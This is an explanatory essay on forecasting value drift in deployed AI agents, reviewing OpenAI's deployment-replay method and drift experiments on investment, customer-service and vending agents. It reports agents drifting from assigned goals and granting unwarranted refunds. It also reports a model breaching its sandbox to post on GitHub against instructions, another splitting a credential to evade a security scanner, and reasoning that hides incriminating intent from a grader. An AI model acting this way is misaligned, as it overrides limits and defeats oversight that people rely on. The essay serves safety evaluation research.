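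To measure realism, the researchers showed a language-model judge the real and simulated versions of the last turn and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to those in real use.

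A score near 50% means only that this judge couldn't tell the difference. The researchers had adjusted the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. In July, with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the tested model and the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time. Because the tested model and the judge had both changed, the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the simulator had got worse.

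Within that last turn, the method combines log replay with closed-loop simulation. The user's messages are recorded, but the simulated tools respond to what the agent does. If the agent deletes a file and then looks for it, the tool should report that the file is gone. Researchers who study drift could simulate the refund agent's order system and customer database in the same way.

The July results offer some support for it. The simulation predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. Some of the replayed sessions came from a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on an older model's sessions.

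The results also depend on what the grader can detect. To identify misaligned behaviour, it checks the model's reasoning for signs of intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Part of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the grader missed. Comparing the forecast with real use would not reveal this, because the same grader produces both numbers.

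### What a single reply can show about drift

Suppose the shop's current refund agent has been working since February, and the developer wants to replace its model in May. The developer could use Deployment Simulation to give the new model the old agent's notes and have it decide a recorded claim. This test would be useful because the new model will inherit those notes.

But the test can't show what notes the new model would have written itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old agent refuses 10% of claims every week, and that the new model refuses claims at 1.05 times the rate in its notes, then adds its own decisions to them. Working from its own notes, the new model would refuse 10.5% of claims after one week and about 36% after 26. In a replay, it always starts from the old agent's notes, so all 26 weekly tests give 10.5%. For changes that small, the forecasts of direction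 were also little better than guessing.

Williams and colleagues mention that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. That makes sense for behaviours that depend mainly on the latest request, but it gives little reason to expect the same for drift, which builds up through an agent's own earlier decisions.

In OpenAI's tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, a simulated user responds to each answer and tries to draw out a bad one. OpenAI built these conversations to be difficult, so they don't give real failure rates. In the self-harm conversations, about 14% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke the rules, whereas in real use the grader flagged GPT-5.4 for self-harm content in about 4 replies per 100,000. OpenAI's replay has realistic frequencies, but its conversations don't react to the model. To estimate how often agents drift,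 researchers would need both realistic frequencies and reactions.

The simulation also tests a fixed model, so if a developer keeps training an agent on data from its use, the forecast applies to the version before that training. Even for a fixed model, each regenerated reply is a very short run, so pooling a million of them is still a problem.

OpenAI says the method also can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that favours risky conversations, but they add that this won't work if a new model's abilities create dangers that old conversations don't bring out.

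Drift can fall below that limit even if it isn't especially rare. An agent that handles 100 claims a week makes 2,600 decisions in 26 weeks. If one agent in a hundred drifts during that time, drift begins at one decision in 260,000. Bad decisions may be common afterwards, but the developer would find them by replay only if its records included agents that had already drifted.

### Changing rates without a changing model

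The study also found that misbehaviour rates changed from week to week while the same model was in service. For the typical behaviour, these weekly changes were larger than the difference between one model and the next. A new model made a bigger difference than the weekly changes only among the behaviours that varied most.

This isn't evidence of value drift, because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during those periods, and users may have asked for different things. Chance also plays a part. The study's sample of about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.1 covered four weeks, or about 50,000 a week. A behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would occur two or three times a week, so it could easily seem to double or halve from one week to the next.

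Researchers who look for drift in real use will have the same difficulty. If the refund agent refuses more claims in August than in February, the reason may be that more customers sent doubtful claims after the summer sales. Retesting the agent on its February claims would rule out that explanation, but it would not rule out a change in the agent's instructions.

Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations would probably reduce the forecasting error, but a six-month forecast for an agent would still depend on customers who haven't written to it yet.

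### Failures that appeared in long internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed. The failures appeared when a small number of employees used a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and strengthened its safeguards before restoring limited use.

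In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restricted environment that blocked outside access, found one and submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up on this step. A 20-minute test would have ended while the model was still inside its restrictions.

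In another case, a security scanner blocked the model after detecting an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself. It now uses a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.

The post doesn't say whether OpenAI had run Deployment Simulation on this model, so the incidents don't prove that the method failed, but they illustrate how it depends on old conversations. If earlier models stopped at the first obstacle, their recorded conversations contain few examples of what a model does after trying for an hour.

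Neither incident is clearly value drift. A tendency to persist may have been present from the start and become visible only when the task was long enough. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. An agent that forgets a rule may take the same action as one that has stopped giving it priority. Reminding the agent of the rule could help distinguish the two cases, since a reminder should correct forgetting but might not change the agent's priorities.

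Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It notes that the model didn't necessarily try the same thing again, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction was imperfect. A replay without an incident could therefore mean only that the model happened to act differently that time. If the model repeats an action in half of replays on average, researchers need five replays for a 97% chance of seeing it at least once.

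## Drift experiments so far, and whether a scenario library for drift is possible

Replaying one reply at a time can't show how an agent changes, so other researchers have given agents simulated jobs and measured their behaviour over many steps. These experiments are closer to compressed runs, but most are much shorter than six months of an agent's work.

### Agents that manage an investment fund

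Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent to pursue a goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low. They then showed it emails from investors and news articles in favor of a competing goal, such as profit, none of which contained an order to switch. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and ran every experiment 20 times.

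The drift score measured how much smaller a share of its budget an agent invested in line with its goal under pressure than without it. A drop from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. After 30 steps, scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents that had to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents that had to maximise profit. Drift almost disappeared when the agents were instructed to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the other one.

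This experiment doesn't show whether the change would have lasted, because the pressure continued until the end. An agent with only a brief instruction might also reasonably treat the investors' emails as information about what its employer wants.

A second experiment is closer to value drift. The agents first had to pursue profit temporarily, for up to 64 steps, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, although it sometimes kept shares it should have sold. If all 240 runs were alike, they would show with 95% confidence that the rate of drift in its purchases was below about 1.2%. But the runs covered several settings, and 20 runs without drift in one setting would only show that the rate there was below about 14%.

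Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, the agents mostly drifted much less. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. An agent's record of its past behaviour therefore seems to matter more than the length of the run. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

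Each step represents three months of trading, so the longest runs cover 18.5 simulated years. But the agent went through only 74 rounds of decisions, so these runs aren't evidence about 18 years of use. Arike and colleagues don't claim they are. They consider their simulation too simple to measure drift reliably in the best models, and advise against using it to compare future ones.

### Drift that one agent passes to another

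*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across ten runs per model, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had managed for 30 steps while drifting from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. A new model in the refund shop might similarly pick up drift from the old model's notes.

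All the takeovers in this experiment started from the same 30-step history, so ten runs amount to ten attempts at one history. The result also depends on the job. In a simulated emergency department, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered after a takeover. (An agent that put the sickest patients first counted as drifting, because the score measures departure from the assigned goal, whether or not the goal is a good one.)

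Some of the measured drift may have been confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the instructions stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. Menon and colleagues also found signs of evaluation awareness in some transcripts.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

In these experiments, the agents' only memory was the record of the run. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that save lessons for later tasks, as the refund agent does. In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary programming problems three times and wrote down strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with its strategies in view. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the figure to only 66.9%.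 The researchers compared the agent with no memories and with all its memories, so the result doesn't show how much each round contributed.

In another experiment, much like the refund example, a customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed, so a 50-round test would have missed the problem. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund after round 50, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

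Ten test requests are too few to measure the failure rate precisely, and the logs can't prove that this one refund caused the change. Researchers could test whether it did by repeating the later rounds from the same saved memory, with and without the refund.

Shao and colleagues found that models trained on their own output gradually became less safe over 200 training steps. A short test with frequent measurements might catch the start of such a decline, but not a sudden change like the one after the refund.

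### Projections that look like observations

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most precise figures for when drift begins, but they are projections from a simulation, not observations of deployed agents. Rath simulated 847 workflows in which several agents cooperate on office tasks, financial analysis or compliance checks. In the simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, a relative drop of 42%.

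If the refund agent handled 100 claims a week, with one interaction per claim, a median of 73 would mean that half of such agents drifted in their first week. That number is a poor basis for planning a deployment because it depends on how Rath modelled the agents. Rath also uses "drift" more broadly. The score combines 12 measures, and some of them, such as answer length and tool choice, can change while an agent's priorities stay the same.

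The timescale is also easy to misread. The simulated workflows represent 3 to 18 months of work, but the paper calls these periods "observation windows" in its list of limitations. Half the workflows contained no more than 127 interactions.

### The questions for a driving simulator, applied to drift

Critics of driving simulators ask which conditions a test covers, how it counts exposure and whether the surroundings react. The drift studies differ on all three:

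| Study | Conditions covered | Exposure counted in | Do the surroundings react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | One investment fund with two opposed goals | Simulated quarters | Partly: holdings change and praise follows drift, but most messages are fixed in advance |
| Menon and colleagues | A similar fund and an emergency department | Simulated quarters or updates to the queue | Partly: untreated patients may die, for example |
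| Shao and colleagues | Coding, customer service and short cases in four fields | Rounds of learning or customer conversations | Yes in the 100-round run, no in the short cases |
| Rath | Three kinds of office work | Interactions between modelled agents | Only within the model |

These units can't be added together, and no study offers a way to convert them into agent-weeks. OpenAI compared the results from its replayed conversations with deployed behaviour, but none of these studies makes such a comparison for its agents, so the studies' simulator bias is unknown.

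None of the researchers claims that such runs are equivalent to a real deployment. Rath comes closest, by assigning months to the simulated workflows, but recommends long simulations as stress tests before release. Menon and colleagues also recommend long simulations before release, and they want developers to keep monitoring agents' contexts after deployment.

AI agents have run a vending business both in simulation and in reality. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine for up to 222 simulated days, which took five to ten hours of real time. Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, then worked with the AI company Anthropic to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes. Customers talked the agent into discounts, and within days of announcing that it would stop offering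 them, it started again. The simulation could not have revealed this weakness because its customers reacted to prices but couldn't haggle. Comparing the two projects therefore shows that a simulator can leave out an important cause of failure, but it provides little evidence about drift. Backlund and Petersson measured the agents' net worth, not their priorities, and tested different models from the one in the shop. The real agent once claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, but this wasn't a lasting change, since it returned to normal within about a day. In a longer second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company kept changing the models, tools and instructions, and its employees grew tired of asking for discounts, any of which could explain a change in the agent's behaviour.

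### Ten trillion histories

A scenario library could be an alternative to long runs through typical work for finding drift, but its scenarios would be harder to set up than those used for driving. A driving scenario lasts seconds, and engineers can start it with the car in the same state every time. A drift scenario has to include the agent's whole history, because the agent's response to an event may depend on everything it has done and written down before.

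Suppose the refund agent can encounter 20 types of event, such as praise, a complaint or a doubtful claim. Testing each type separately takes 20 tests. Testing every ordered history of ten events takes 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, which at one second each would take about 325,000 years. If order didn't matter, there would be only about 20 million histories, roughly 500,000 times fewer. Six months of real work contains thousands of events, so the number of possible histories is far larger still.

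This number matters less if drift depends on only a few of the events. Suppose drift requires two particular events in a particular order, with anything in between. There are only 400 ordered pairs, and a history of ten events can contain up to 45 of them. A hundred random histories would have about a 95% chance of including every pair at least once. If drift requires three events, testers would need about 1,000 histories for similar coverage.

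Testers would need more histories if harmful pairs of events don't always cause drift. If each pair does so only one time in ten, they would need about 1,000 histories to have the same chance of seeing every harmful pair cause drift. The time between events may matter too. Chu warns that a malicious document found during a web search could corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. A library with histories of ten consecutive events could miss this if the agent behaves differently only after a long gap.

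The experiments give some reason to think a scenario library for drift is possible. Shao and colleagues trace the customer-service agent's collapse to one refund and its rating, which a library could easily include. In the investment fund, drift seems to come from many repetitions of similar behaviour, so testers could vary the number of repetitions without trying every possible order. But Shao and colleagues didn't test whether the refund would have had the same effect in round 5, when the agent had fewer memories. If it wouldn't have, testers would also need to vary the agent's earlier history.

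### A library of known mechanisms

Waymo's library contains examples of each type of conflict, not every possible drive. Agent developers could likewise collect examples of known causes of drift, such as constant pressure from users, a temporary goal that outlasts its purpose, habits inherited from an older model, or praise that turns an exception into a rule.

Shao and colleagues built a small library of this kind, with 40 hand-written cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contains a record of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a record of successfully reassuring patients, then advised someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models acted unsafely in more than 60% of cases when given these records, while none of the tested models did without them. The researchers wrote the cases to bring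 out this problem, so the figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary use.

A library can still rank models and compare safeguards. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions in these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest. Telling the models to treat their memories only as references reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. However, 40 cases can reveal only large differences, because the margin of error for a model that fails in 60% of them is about 15 percentage points.

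The ranking of models can also depend on the cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues gave agents a brief instruction to maximise profit and then put them under pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted the most, but when the agents had to give up a temporary goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted the least. A single score for the whole library would hide this difference, so developers should report each cause separately, as Waymo does with its groups of conflicts.

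Ready-made histories make these tests quick, but they remove differences in the histories that models would produce themselves. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases drifted when it continued GPT-4o mini's history, which never happened with its own. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that a shared history may make a careful model look worse and a careless one look better. Developers could use ready-made histories for quick comparisons and let each model produce its own in fewer, longer runs.

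Those longer runs would also need checks on the agent's priorities along the way. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, makes the related point that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. A refund agent could finish with healthy finances either because it treated customers well or because it refused valid claims.

A library built from known causes of drift will miss unknown ones. Anthropic couldn't explain why its shopkeeping agent started to claim it was human, so nobody could have written a scenario with the right trigger. Waymo found the gaps in its driving library by comparing it with conflicts from real test drives. To check a drift library the same way, developers would need records of agents whose priorities changed while they worked, and none of the four drift studies collected any.
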